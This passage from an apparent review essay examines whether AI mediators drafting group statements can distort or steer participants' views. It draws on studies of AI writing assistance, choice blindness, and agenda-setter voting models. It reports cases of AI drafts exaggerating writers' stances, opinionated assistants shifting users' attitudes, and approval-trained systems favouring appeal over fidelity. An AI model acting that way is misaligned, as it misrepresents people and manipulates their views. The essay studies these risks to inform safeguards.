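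The writers would not have chosen all of these changes. On average, they rated the acceptability of AI making their opinions seem more extreme at 35 out of 100. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a warning about such effects before editing the text and again before choosing between the two versions. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that being unaware of possible distortion probably does not explain why writers preferred the AI's text. But a general warning doesn't show writers which sentence was altered, so they could still have missed the changes in their own paragraphs.

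The comparison may also overstate the AI's distortion, because the researchers measured it against how the writer's own paragraph came across, and people do not always write what they mean. Of those who preferred the AI's version, 52.1 per cent said that it reflected their opinion better. Someone with a firm view and a hesitant style may be right about this. But that would explain the added confidence better than it would explain, for instance, readers' impression that the writers were richer and better educated.

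If a mediator makes both sides of a dispute sound more extreme, the exaggerations may partly cancel when it merges them into a group statement, but a lean towards one side would remain. Either distortion could matter to outside readers, who trusted AI-assisted writers more than other writers in further tests by Röttger and colleagues.

An assistant can also change what the writer thinks. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the attitudes they reported in a later survey. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of writing with AI, users often don't notice such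 shifts. A vote on the final text would not reveal the change, so a convener would need a record of what participants thought before using the assistant, such as the opinions that Habermas Machine participants write at the start.

### Summaries of more comments than anyone can read

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* presents DeliberationBank, a dataset that shows what people can judge about a summary without reading the opinions it summarizes. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from US residents, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five models write 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy.

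These raters had not contributed to the summaries and did not see the original comments. They could tell whether their own view was included, but a summary could leave out someone else's view and still seem complete and neutral to them. Members of a very large deliberation would be in a similar position when voting on a final text, so they could easily miss the models' weaker coverage of minority views.

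The paper also lists order bias among the models' systematic weaknesses, so a summary can depend on the order of the comments the model receives. Two people who make equally good points could get different amounts of space because of where their comments appear in a file. They couldn't discover this by reading the summary, but the convener could by shuffling the comments and running the model again.

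Using another language model to check the summary is less promising. General-purpose models' ratings of the summaries never correlated with people's above 0.4. The judge that the researchers trained on human ratings did better. Its ranking of the five models that had written the summaries correlated with people's at 0.9 for suitability for policy, but at 0.6 for how well the summaries represented individual opinions. With only five models to rank, the difference could be chance. If it is real, approval is easier for a machine to predict than faithful representation, and a mediator that relies on such predictions will be better at producing approval.

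### Evidence of smaller shifts

Some studies find only small effects. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) recruited 894 people for two studies of three-person groups with AI facilitators instructed to remain neutral. In one task, participants discussed either police use of live facial recognition or work requirements for Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In both studies, they moved towards the proposal they discussed by an average of only 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. The shift was this small whether the facilitators followed instructions written by the researchers, as in the first study, or rules that a language model derived from the first study's conversations, as in the second. The Habermas Machine's bias analysis is also somewhat reassuring, as it found no significant link between the machine's slant and changes of opinion.

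Every group in these two studies had an AI facilitator, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the 0.15 came from the facilitator and how much from talking to two other people. An average can also hide larger movements in opposite directions. The figure is also larger than it looks. The scale spans four points, so 0.15 is nearly 4 per cent of its length, while the summariser in the charity study moved 3.8 per cent of the budget. Opinions and budget shares are different things, but shifts of similar relative size can evidently be called slight in one paper and steering in another.

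A facilitator's design may matter more than whether it is an AI. The rules in the second study favoured asking one person one question over offering the group a numerical template. A facilitator that follows them would be less likely to turn a passing suggestion of 50/50/0 into the proposal the group is discussing.

### When approval is also the training target

Developers often use people's approval to train the mediator, as Tessler and colleagues did with the Habermas Machine. Parisi and colleagues point out that developers also train and select many general-purpose models on human preferences. A vote on the draft then tests the mediator on something it was already trained or selected to do, which is to win approval. If people tend to overrate confident prose, training on their ratings will produce confident prose, and participants will overrate it again when they vote.

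Liu and colleagues saw how a scorer's quirks can become a system's behaviour. They used a language model as a judge to improve their facilitator's rules, but the first version agreed poorly with human raters. Training with it produced a rule that the facilitator should speak once every set number of turns, which no human rater had endorsed. They rewrote the judge's instructions until it agreed much better with people. This removes the judge's own quirks but would leave any that people share.

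People may favour facilitators that talk a lot. In the first charity study, participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini, which wrote well over 500 words per discussion, to Haiku, which wrote about 226. Liu and colleagues' second facilitator used 29 per cent fewer words than their first, and participants rated it as less productive, even after the researchers allowed for their lower initial expectations of AI. Yet the groups' results did not differ reliably. These participants may have valued help that the outcome measures missed. But a developer who trained a facilitator only on their ratings would make it more talkative, giving it more opportunities to steer.

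However, people may like a text because it is accurate. Participants found the Habermas Machine's statements clear and informative, and these are real merits in a group statement. Approval also depends to some degree on accuracy. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some members' opinions, those members agreed less with the resulting statement. A mediator that learned from approval to avoid such drops in agreement would represent people better.

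Both arguments can be right, depending on what else wins approval. Suppose that a text's approval is the sum of its fidelity to participants' views and its appeal, meaning everything else that attracts votes, such as fluency or a confident tone. Let f and a be the standard deviations of fidelity and appeal across possible drafts, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If both are normally distributed, choosing drafts for higher approval brings, for each extra point of approval, an average of

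(f² + ρfa) / (f² + a² + 2ρfa)

points of fidelity. If appeal varies twice as much as fidelity and the two are unrelated, the result is 0.2. The pursuit of approval then makes texts more faithful, although four-fifths of the gain is appeal. If the correlation is −0.6, the result is about −0.08, and each gain in approval costs a little fidelity. (These values are invented.)

The case against approval is therefore strongest where appealing texts tend to be less faithful. Röttger and colleagues found signs of this. When they trained reward models to choose AI paragraphs that distorted the writer's stance less, writers accepted the resulting texts less often. A short instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the distortion. However, these writers were approving paragraphs about their own opinions, and members of a group may be less tolerant of exaggeration in a text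 that also represents them. None of these experiments measured how fidelity relates to appeal in group statements. Until one does, a convener whose mediator was trained on approval needs some evidence of accuracy that was not used in its training, such as a comparison of the final text with the opinions participants wrote before they saw a draft.

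## Whether people notice changes to views they are asked to endorse

A participant who approves a draft has to compare it with what they said earlier, usually from memory. Psychologists have studied a similar task by secretly altering people's survey answers and then asking them to confirm or explain the altered versions. Many people do not notice the change, and some defend the altered answer, an effect called choice blindness. The detection rate is the share of participants who notice a given distortion, but most of these studies pool everyone's answers and report the share of alterations that people caught.

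### Reversing a moral opinion with a clipboard

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2005. Participants chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that people hardly care about such choices, and suggested that a test with moral issues would be more convincing.

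Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran that test in 2012. Strandberg's doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes* (2020), describes the method. Participants rated how far they agreed with moral statements on two pages attached to a clipboard. Some statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were next to statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that a practice was "morally reprehensible" now seemed to have strongly agreed that it was "morally defensible".

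The experimenter asked participants to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and to explain their answers. To rule out misreading, the experimenter restated each position in the form "so you do agree that...". Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) puts the share of reversals that people caught at between 33 and 50 per cent. Independent raters who tried to guess participants' ratings from their explanations alone found no discernible difference between the reversed answers and the genuine ones.

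### Adding up altered answers

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues applied the method to party politics in the month before Sweden's 2010 general election. They asked 160 people for their voting intention and their views on 12 statements that divided the left and right coalitions, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased". For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first. Participants explained some of the answers, worked out with the experimenter which coalition the answers favoured overall, and gave their voting intention again.

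The experimenter altered an average of 6.8 answers per person and asked about 4.0 of them. Participants corrected 0.9 of these, or 22 per cent. They usually said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected the experimenter. Just over half the participants corrected at least one answer. Yet 92 per cent had a final total that contradicted their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. At least 45 per cent of participants must therefore have corrected something and then accepted a total that was still wrong. Similarly, a participant might get one clause of a group statement corrected, feel that they have checked the text, and approve it even though its overall direction has not changed.

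As Hall and colleagues point out, participants had watched the experimenter add up the answers, so anyone who had missed the alterations had good reason to accept the total. The 92 per cent who accepted it are therefore not separate evidence of blindness. More surprisingly, voting intentions moved towards the false total by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in the control group, and 10 per cent of participants switched from one coalition to the other. The paper's headline figure, that 48 per cent were open to changing sides, is less informative because it includes the 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after.

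This effect on voting did not replicate in Argentina, where Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used political statements both in person and online and found no change in voting intentions (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). Participants were less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. A vote that records only yes or no would miss this kind of doubt.

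### Attitudes a week later

The researchers in the Swedish study revealed the trick before participants went home, whereas Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. In their first experiment, 140 people rated 12 political statements on a tablet and then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Participants read each statement aloud and said whether they agreed with it, and half of them also gave reasons. Every answer had a "change" button beside it, and the experimenter mentioned the button to anyone who hesitated. Participants corrected only 48.4 per cent of the altered answers.

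Participants then rated the same statements twice more on paper. The software had chosen at random which answers to alter, so comparing altered and unaltered answers gives a fair estimate of the effect. A few minutes later, attitudes on the statements with altered answers had moved about 13 points further towards the false answer on a 100-point scale. After a week, the difference was about 5 points.

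The effect looks larger for the alterations that participants accepted. A week later, 41 per cent of those attitudes were on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer, compared with 12 per cent of unaltered ones. But participants had been less confident about their original answers in these cases (56 out of 100, against 70 for those where they corrected the alteration), and attitudes held with less confidence may be more likely to change anyway.

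A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings. In his thesis, Strandberg combines the two experiments and estimates that accepting an alteration moved later answers by 16.6 points, and that giving reasons for it added another 9.8. But participants who had to give reasons corrected 54.5 per cent of the alterations, compared with 44.6 per cent for those who did not. A facilitator who asks assembly members why they support a clause might therefore expose more errors, but also strengthen members' attachment to the errors that remain.

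### Who objects, and in what setting

Interest in politics seems to do little to help people notice changes. Hall and colleagues found that participants who called themselves politically engaged, or certain of their views, corrected no more answers than others did, and Strandberg mentions politicians and political commentators who missed alterations. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019), 118 people corrected 58.4 per cent of alterations to their political answers. The researchers also measured participants' political awareness, how much they enjoy thinking, how much they value consistency, and how central and firmly held each attitude was, but only the extremity of the original answer predicted correction. Individual differences may still matter, because people who did better on a short test of careful reasoning corrected more alterations in the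 second tablet experiment.

If extremity matters in the same way for group statements, a mediator will be able to shift people with moderate views more than those at either extreme. No experiment has tested this, but it would matter because moderates' support often decides whether a text passes.

*Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports two US experiments in which participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump as leaders, and the researchers then changed their more extreme ratings to moderate ones. Participants corrected 12 per cent of the changes on paper and 41 per cent online. The researchers suggest that the online changes were easier to question because people know websites malfunction but have never seen ink move on a page. This explanation is only a possibility, because the two versions also differed in their instructions, the number of changes, and whether participants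 explained themselves aloud or in writing.

People also seem to become more alert with practice. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 participants detected the first alteration 35.2 per cent of the time and the third 46.6 per cent of the time. A group that approves only one statement, at the end, does not get that practice.

### Noticing without objecting

These experiments mostly count a change as undetected if the participant does not mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many participants notice and keep quiet. They had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs on a screen, and eight times showed them the one they had rejected. Participants reported 56.4 per cent of these swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the manipulation, participants identified 84.5 per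 cent of the swaps and wrongly picked out only about 3 per cent of the other trials. The ten people who had reported nothing during the experiment identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps afterwards. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

The participants' pupils, which tend to widen with surprise, also widened more on swapped trials, including those they did not report. Silent detection was less common in a second experiment with black-and-white faces, where 23 people reported 59.8 per cent of swaps at the time and identified only 43.5 per cent afterwards. Both experiments were small, and neither involved opinions. They suggest that some people who stay silent do notice the change, but they don't show how many would silently notice a reversed political answer.

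Wu argues that when people's choices serve as training data for AI, it makes no difference whether they noticed a swap they didn't report, since the label is false either way. Similarly, a vote for a distorted statement, cast without objection, counts as approval whether or not the voter noticed the distortion. But the remedies differ. People who notice and say nothing might speak up if the organiser asked "does any sentence misstate what you said?" instead of only "do you approve?". People who don't notice need something to compare the text with, such as a copy of their original comments.

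### Judging text that someone else wrote

The experiments on opinions altered participants' own answers. Wu's experiment comes closer to ratification because it used text written by AI. Fifty people, recruited online, each saw 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. For four of the pairs, the next page labelled the rejected response as the participant's choice and asked them to justify it. Participants raised no objection to 91 per cent of these swaps (95 per cent interval 86 to 94), and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

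One participant chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Other justifications drew on the response the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that some memory of the choice remained.

The 91 per cent is probably higher than a comparable figure for group statements. Participants had no stake in the texts and often no strong preference between them. Their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said the response was not the one they had selected, so criticism of the text did not count. The swap also misrepresented which text a person had chosen, whereas a slanted group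 statement misrepresents what people think.

### Agreement with a statement because it is there

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Survey researchers measure it by asking half of a sample whether they agree with a claim and the other half whether they agree with its opposite. If everyone had a view and answered on the content alone, the two shares agreeing would add up to 100 per cent, so any excess is acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe a well-known US example in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60 per cent agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57 per cent of a comparable group agreed with the reverse, an excess of about 17 points. When the researchers instead asked people to pick one of the two claims, about 46 per cent blamed individuals.

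A majority would therefore have approved either claim if it had been put to a vote alone, so whoever chose the wording would have chosen the result. The effect should be smaller for assembly members who have discussed an issue for several weekends, since they presumably have firmer views than survey respondents. Still, participants in the Habermas Machine experiments were asked whether they agreed with a statement, which invites acquiescence. The final vote avoids most of this problem because participants had to choose between the initial and revised texts.

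Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, does not explain choice blindness. Hall and colleagues worded some of their 12 statements to favour one coalition and some to favour the other, so an answer sheet that favoured either coalition had to include both agreement and disagreement. Participants accepted false answers of both kinds.

### Anchoring on the first draft

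A first draft can also anchor people, meaning that their judgements tend to stay too close to the first value or proposal they see. Most of the evidence on anchoring concerns numbers. Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie (2006) pooled negotiation experiments and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening figure and the final outcome. Part of this effect may be sensible, because an opening offer can indicate what the other side will accept. A draft group statement also carries information about what other members think, so some movement towards it need not be a mistake.

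Direct evidence on text is thinner. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers left most of the AI's paragraphs unedited. Anchoring would produce this result, but so would satisfaction with the paragraph, or reluctance to do more work. A cleaner test would give similar groups drafts that lean in opposite directions and let them edit freely. If the drafts started 20 points apart and the edited versions ended 12 points apart, 60 per cent of the difference would have survived. (These figures are invented.)

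People who compare two drafts may also overlook what the drafts share. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) describes a study in which people who saw two prototypes of a design commented on the differences and neglected the choices that both shared. They may not have noticed those choices, or may have thought the designer didn't want comments on them. The study was about design, but by analogy, participants who choose between two versions of a group statement could easily fail to challenge a framing that both versions share.

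### From one's own answer to a group statement

In these experiments, people often accepted a changed text even when they had given the original answer minutes earlier and had a chance to correct it. This suggests that approval alone does not show that participants have checked a statement against their views. However, it would not be reasonable to apply the 22 per cent detection rate, or any other rate from these studies, to a citizens' assembly.

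Distortion could be harder to notice in a group statement than in a survey answer. Reversing a survey answer contradicts something definite the participant has just said, whereas a group statement is supposed to differ from each member's opinion. A member who wrote that the voting age should fall to 16, and then reads that the group "would consider" this, can assume that others were more cautious. Where members deal only with the mediator, as in the Habermas Machine, they can't easily check that assumption. The change is also much smaller than a reversal. Hall and colleagues moved answers by an average of 36 points out of 100 and found that the size of the move didn't affect whether people corrected it, but they tested nothing as slight as a change of verb.

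Other differences should make readers more alert. People in the survey experiments had strong reason to trust the altered answer, because it appeared to be in their own handwriting or on a form they had just completed. Readers of a mediator's draft have no such reason. A critique round also invites objections, whereas most choice blindness experiments avoid drawing attention to possible errors. And a group has many readers, so one member's objection might expose a distortion that everyone else missed. This is less likely if members tend to miss the same things. In the first tablet experiment, 32 per cent of participants corrected neither alteration and 28 per cent corrected both, slightly more than the 27 and 23 per cent expected if every correction were independent. Some people are apparently more watchful than others, so adding readers may help somewhat less than their number suggests.

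In the closest test with group statements, Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some members' opinions. Those members agreed slightly less with the result, but the researchers did not ask whether they had noticed anything missing. It is therefore still unclear whether people are better or worse at spotting distortion in a group statement than in their own altered answers. An experiment could test this by giving some participants a faithful statement and others a slanted one, and asking both groups to mark any sentence that misreports the discussion.

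## Up-or-down votes, amendment rights and the drafter's advantage

Participants who notice a distortion still need a way to act on it. In an up-or-down vote, they can accept or reject a text but not change it, so a member who objects to one clause has to decide whether the whole text is better than the alternative. Political economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly in referendums on public spending. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed that whoever writes the proposal can win approval for a result that most voters would have changed if they could.

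### The agenda-setter model

In this model, voters choose between a single proposal and the reversion point, which is whatever happens if the proposal fails. The agenda setter writes the proposal and wants to spend as much as possible. The setter knows every voter's preferences and needs the support of half of them. Nobody else can make a proposal, so voters can't hold out for the one they like best.

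A simple version places all possible texts on a line. Suppose a group is writing a statement about lowering the voting age, and the texts range from 0 (weakest support for the change) to 10 (strongest). Each member has an ideal point x, the text they would most like. A member accepts text y over reversion point q when y is at least as close to their ideal:

|y − x| ≤ |q − x|

If the reversion point q is below the member's ideal point x, the member accepts any text from q to 2x − q. For example, a member whose ideal is 5 and who faces a reversion point of 2 would end up 3 points from their ideal if the text failed, so they accept any text within 3 points of it, from 2 to 8.

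In an example with five members, the ideal points are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The reversion point is 2, perhaps an existing council policy that barely supports the change, and the drafter would like a text at 9. The members accept texts up to 4, 6, 8, 10 and 14, although the scale stops at 10. The drafter needs three votes, so the strongest text that can pass is 8, with the votes of the members at 5, 6 and 8. The member at 5 is indifferent between 8 and 2, but in the model, indifferent members vote yes.

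If members could freely amend the draft, someone could propose a text at 5, the median member's ideal. That text would beat 8 by four votes to one, and it would beat every other text on the line because at least three members would prefer it. The result would then be 5, so controlling the wording moves the result 3 points in the drafter's favor under majority rule. If the text needed four votes, the drafter could get no further than 6.

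This can happen without deception, even if all five members have read the text closely and understood exactly how it differs from what they want. Measures that help people notice distortions would not change the result, because the members who vote yes have no better option.

### Why a worse reversion point helps the drafter

The drafter's advantage depends on how bad the reversion point is for the members. With the same five members, the results are as follows.

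| Reversion point | Strongest text that passes | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 |

For each point the reversion falls below the median, the drafter can move the text one point above it. In the last row, the drafter gets the text it wanted, at 9, even though all five members would prefer 8. Garrett and McCubbins, in *When Voters Make Laws*, describe a similar choice in local referendums, where voters may have to choose between overcrowded schools and a bond measure they cannot amend.

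For many group statements, the alternative is no statement, which has no place on a line of possible positions. Romer and Rosenthal consider a similar case, in which a highway department asks voters to fund a replacement for an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a sum that every one of them would like to reduce.

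Assembly members who have given up several weekends may likewise see ending without a statement as a very bad outcome. Suppose each of the five members would accept any text within 6 points of their ideal to avoid that. The drafter's text at 9 would then pass unanimously, even though all five would have preferred 8 to 9. Members can therefore unanimously approve a text that they would all change in the same direction.

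In the 1970s, members of the US Congress wanted to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes from a budget of zero every few years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen agencies instead, because legislators would approve a large budget for a popular programme to stop it from closing. A convener who announces that there will be no report unless members agree on one gives its drafter a similar advantage. The convener could reduce that advantage by promising a decent alternative, such as publishing the members' own opinions side by side.

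### How far the model applies to AI drafting

Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the setter model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. It assumes, for example, that the drafter knows what everyone will accept. Human drafters have to guess, but a convener with a preferred text could use a reward model like the Habermas Machine's to estimate how close to that text a statement can come and still be accepted.

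Participants may not know what the drafter wants. Lupia (1992) models referendums in which voters are uncertain about the agenda setter's preferences and know the status quo better than the proposal. In the model, credible endorsements can give these voters some guidance. In an assembly, members who had watched the drafting might offer similar guidance, if the others trusted them.

Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 model also covers only one vote. Voting on a series of drafts does not always give participants more control. Suppose three members have a statement of 12 sentences, four on each member's main concern, and each member cares only about the number of sentences on their own concern. The drafter proposes a version with five sentences each for the first and second members, none for the third, and two on a subject of its own. The first and second members vote for it. The next version has six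 for the first member, none for the second, one for the third and five for the drafter, and the first and third members vote for it. The last version has none for the first member, one for the second, two for the third and nine for the drafter, and the second and third members vote for it. Each version beats the one before by two votes to one, but the final statement has only three sentences on the members' concerns.

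In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) find that foresight does not protect voters in their model, though it might be expected to make them refuse the first step. A setter who can keep making proposals, each adapted to what voters have already accepted, gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone), whatever the starting point. The result applies when policies can vary in many ways, as most texts can. In the earlier example, where positions lie on a single line, the drafter could not continue from 8 to 9 because all five members would vote against the move.

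### Bundling

A drafter can also win approval by combining measures. Suppose five members are considering a lower voting age, more civic education and polling stations in schools. Three of them each favour a different pair of measures, and the other two favour none.

| | Lower voting age | Civic education | Polling stations in schools | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
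| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 4 | No | No | No | No |
| Member 5 | No | No | No | No |
| Result | Fails 2–3 | Fails 2–3 | Fails 2–3 | Passes 3–2 |

The last column assumes that people vote for a package if they like more of its measures than they dislike. A majority then approves the text, although each measure in it has a majority against it. An outside reader who sees only the final vote will probably conclude that the group supports a lower voting age. The result would be different if people felt more strongly about some measures than others. If the first member cared most about keeping polling stations out of schools, they would vote no and the package would fail.

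Bundling can also produce a fair compromise. Suppose each measure gives 3 points to everyone who favours it and takes 1 point from everyone else. Its two supporters would gain 6 points in total and its three opponents would lose 3, yet it would fail on its own. The package lets members support one another's priorities. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, saw people trade votes in this way in laboratory committees that voted on a series of proposals, even when a chair ordered the votes to suit the chair's own interests. Members did little to punish such chairs, who returned support more often than other members did.

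Members who read a single paragraph by an AI mediator may not realise that it combines several measures with different supporters, whereas people who trade votes know that they are doing so. In the Habermas Machine's session on compulsory voting, a separate vote on each clause would have shown whether the group wanted the machine's own spending proposal as well as the opposition to compulsion. But such votes would also break up compromises that members accept only as a whole, so it makes sense for members rather than the drafter to decide whether to divide a text.

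### School budgets in Oregon

The best evidence from real votes comes from school budgets in the US state of Oregon. School boards there could spend up to a certain amount, the reversion point, without asking voters, and needed approval for anything more. State law tied the reversion point to the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6 per cent a year. It varied widely for reasons that had little to do with current needs, and in many districts it was zero or too low to keep the schools open. The reversion point should not have affected budgets if boards proposed what the median voter wanted, but districts with low reversion points should have had larger budgets if boards exploited their control over proposals.

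Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. After allowing for income, the local cost of taxes and the number of students per family, they found that proposed spending was 14.3 per cent higher in districts just below the level needed to keep schools open than in districts just above it. The standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 25 per cent, so the effect probably exists but could be small.

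Voters' beliefs about the reversion point also seem to have mattered. The state gave districts an average of about $229 per student whether or not voters approved the budget, but voters behaved as if this money did not exist. The researchers estimate that nearly all the districts would have been above the threshold if voters had known about it. Many voters therefore seem to have overestimated the threat of closure. A convener who leaves participants unsure what will follow a rejection could strengthen the drafter in the same way.

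Voters rejected the first budget in 42 of the 111 districts, which then needed up to three more votes to pass one. Romer and Rosenthal's (1979) model of such sequences, in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, implied that boards would lower their proposals from one vote to the next. But 16 of the 42 boards put the same budget to voters again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2 per cent. All 42 eventually won. Ladha and colleagues suggest that as closure approached, supporters became more likely to vote and some opponents may have changed sides. A group that rejects a draft could similarly receive almost the same text again, with less time left to discuss it.

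A later change in the law is a better test of whether the reversion point was responsible. Between 1987 and 1990, Oregon districts could spend at least as much as in the previous year even if voters rejected the new budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal report in *The twilight of the setter* that this "safety net" sharply limited boards' ability to use the reversion point as a threat. The model predicts this result, though other changes in those years might have contributed to it.

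The drafter's advantage seems to be greater in large districts. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986, finds that large districts used low reversion budgets to get more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts in New York State and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to the median voter's preference. Perhaps residents of a small district can more easily influence the board before it writes its proposal. If so, members of a small assembly would be less exposed to steering by a drafter than 1,000 people in an online consultation.

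Participants have less to fear from rejecting a group statement than voters do from rejecting a school budget, which can close schools. But they also have less reason to examine the text, since approving a bad statement will not raise their taxes.

### Open and closed amendment rules

Laboratory groups resist drafters more than the simplest model predicts. *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller) reports experiments in which a proposer with a monopoly could bargain with voters but could not impose a favourite outcome. *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control* (Eavey, 1987) tested competing proposers in three-person committees and found that duplicating the proposer's role was not enough to eliminate the proposer's advantage. A convener who asks two AI systems for rival drafts should therefore be cautious, especially if developers trained both to win approval.

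Amendment rights are a more direct remedy. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models the effect of these rights in a legislature that divides a fixed sum by majority vote. Under a closed rule, a randomly chosen member proposes a division and the others vote on it at once. Under an open rule, another randomly chosen member can either offer an amendment or send the proposal to a vote. Under both rules, the sum loses value with every round of delay.

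Suppose five people divide $25 and lose a fifth of it whenever they fail to agree. Under the closed rule, if a proposal is rejected, each member can expect an average of $4, one fifth of the remaining $20. The proposer can therefore offer $4 to two members, keep $17 and leave the other two with nothing. Under the open rule, those two might get the chance to amend the proposal, so leaving them out is riskier.

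Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) tested this in their own *Bargaining in Legislatures*, using the same group size and sums, mostly with students. In proposals that passed, the proposer kept an average of $8.30 under the closed rule and $6.21 under the open rule. Both figures are far below $17, partly because members always refused less than $4 in the first round and often would not accept much less than an equal share. But the rule clearly mattered. In the last five of the 15 divisions in each session, 65 per cent of proposals under the closed rule left two members with $2 or less between them, compared with 4 per cent under the open rule.

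At first, proposers took almost the same share under both rules, but those under the closed rule gradually learned that they could ignore two members. A convener or mediator that runs many deliberations could learn the same lesson, while most participants take part only once.

Members voted mainly according to their own share and paid little attention to whether others got nothing. But when they could amend a proposal, they almost always offered more to the two worst-off members, usually because they were one of those two. The power to amend therefore gave members who had been left out of a proposal some influence that their votes did not. It also gave proposers a reason to ask for less from the start, so it affected even proposals that nobody amended.

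Groups took longer to agree under the open rule, passing only about 75 per cent of proposals in the first round, compared with 96 per cent under the closed rule. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, argue that Baron and Ferejohn underestimated such delays and overestimated how equal the division would be. A proposer in a large group does not know who will get the chance to amend and would have to give up a lot to satisfy everyone. The proposer can therefore do better by being generous to a few members and risking an amendment from the rest. In some cases the delays do so much harm that everyone would have been better off, on average, under a closed rule.

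Their analysis also separates the decision to amend a proposal from the decision to vote for it, which Baron and Ferejohn had treated as one. A member who would amend a proposal if they could may still vote for it to avoid further delay. Many participants in a ratification vote are probably in the same position.

Britz and Gersbach suggest that a small committee, representative of the whole body, could work under an open rule and then put its text to everyone under a closed one. Most members would still face an up-or-down vote, but people like them would have been able to change the text first. This depends on how well the committee represents the other members, and those who volunteer for extra drafting work may not be typical.

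### The limits of amendment

Amendments take time even when they are sincere and useful. If each member of a 100-person assembly proposed one amendment and the group spent three minutes on each, the amendments would take five hours. Organisers can limit the number, as the US House of Representatives does with "structured rules" that permit only specified amendments, but whoever selects the permitted amendments gains some of the drafter's power.

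Free amendment may also fail to produce a stable result. In the five-member example, the text at 5 beats every rival, but only because all the options lie on one line. Romer and Rosenthal show that a reversion point of a different kind, such as the old bridge, can lead to a majority cycle. Suppose three members have ideal points at 2, 6 and 10, and each accepts a text within 3 points of their ideal but would rather have no statement than a text further away. A text at 6 beats a text at 4, because the members at 6 and 10 prefer it. The text at 4 beats having no statement, because the members at 2 and 6 accept it. But having no statement beats the text at 6, which is too far from the members at 2 and 10.

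The order of the votes then decides the result. If the group first chooses between the two texts and then votes on whether to publish the winner, it picks the text at 6 and then votes not to publish it. If it first compares the text at 4 with no statement, it keeps 4 and then replaces it with 6. If it first compares 6 with no statement, it rejects 6 and then chooses 4 over no statement. A chair who knows the members' preferences can get any of the three outcomes while allowing every amendment. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, much of the theory held that an agenda setter has near-dictatorial influence over people who vote sincerely, but considerably less over those who vote strategically. The paper argues that a setter who can use all the agendas that parliamentary practice allows has more influence, even over strategic voters.

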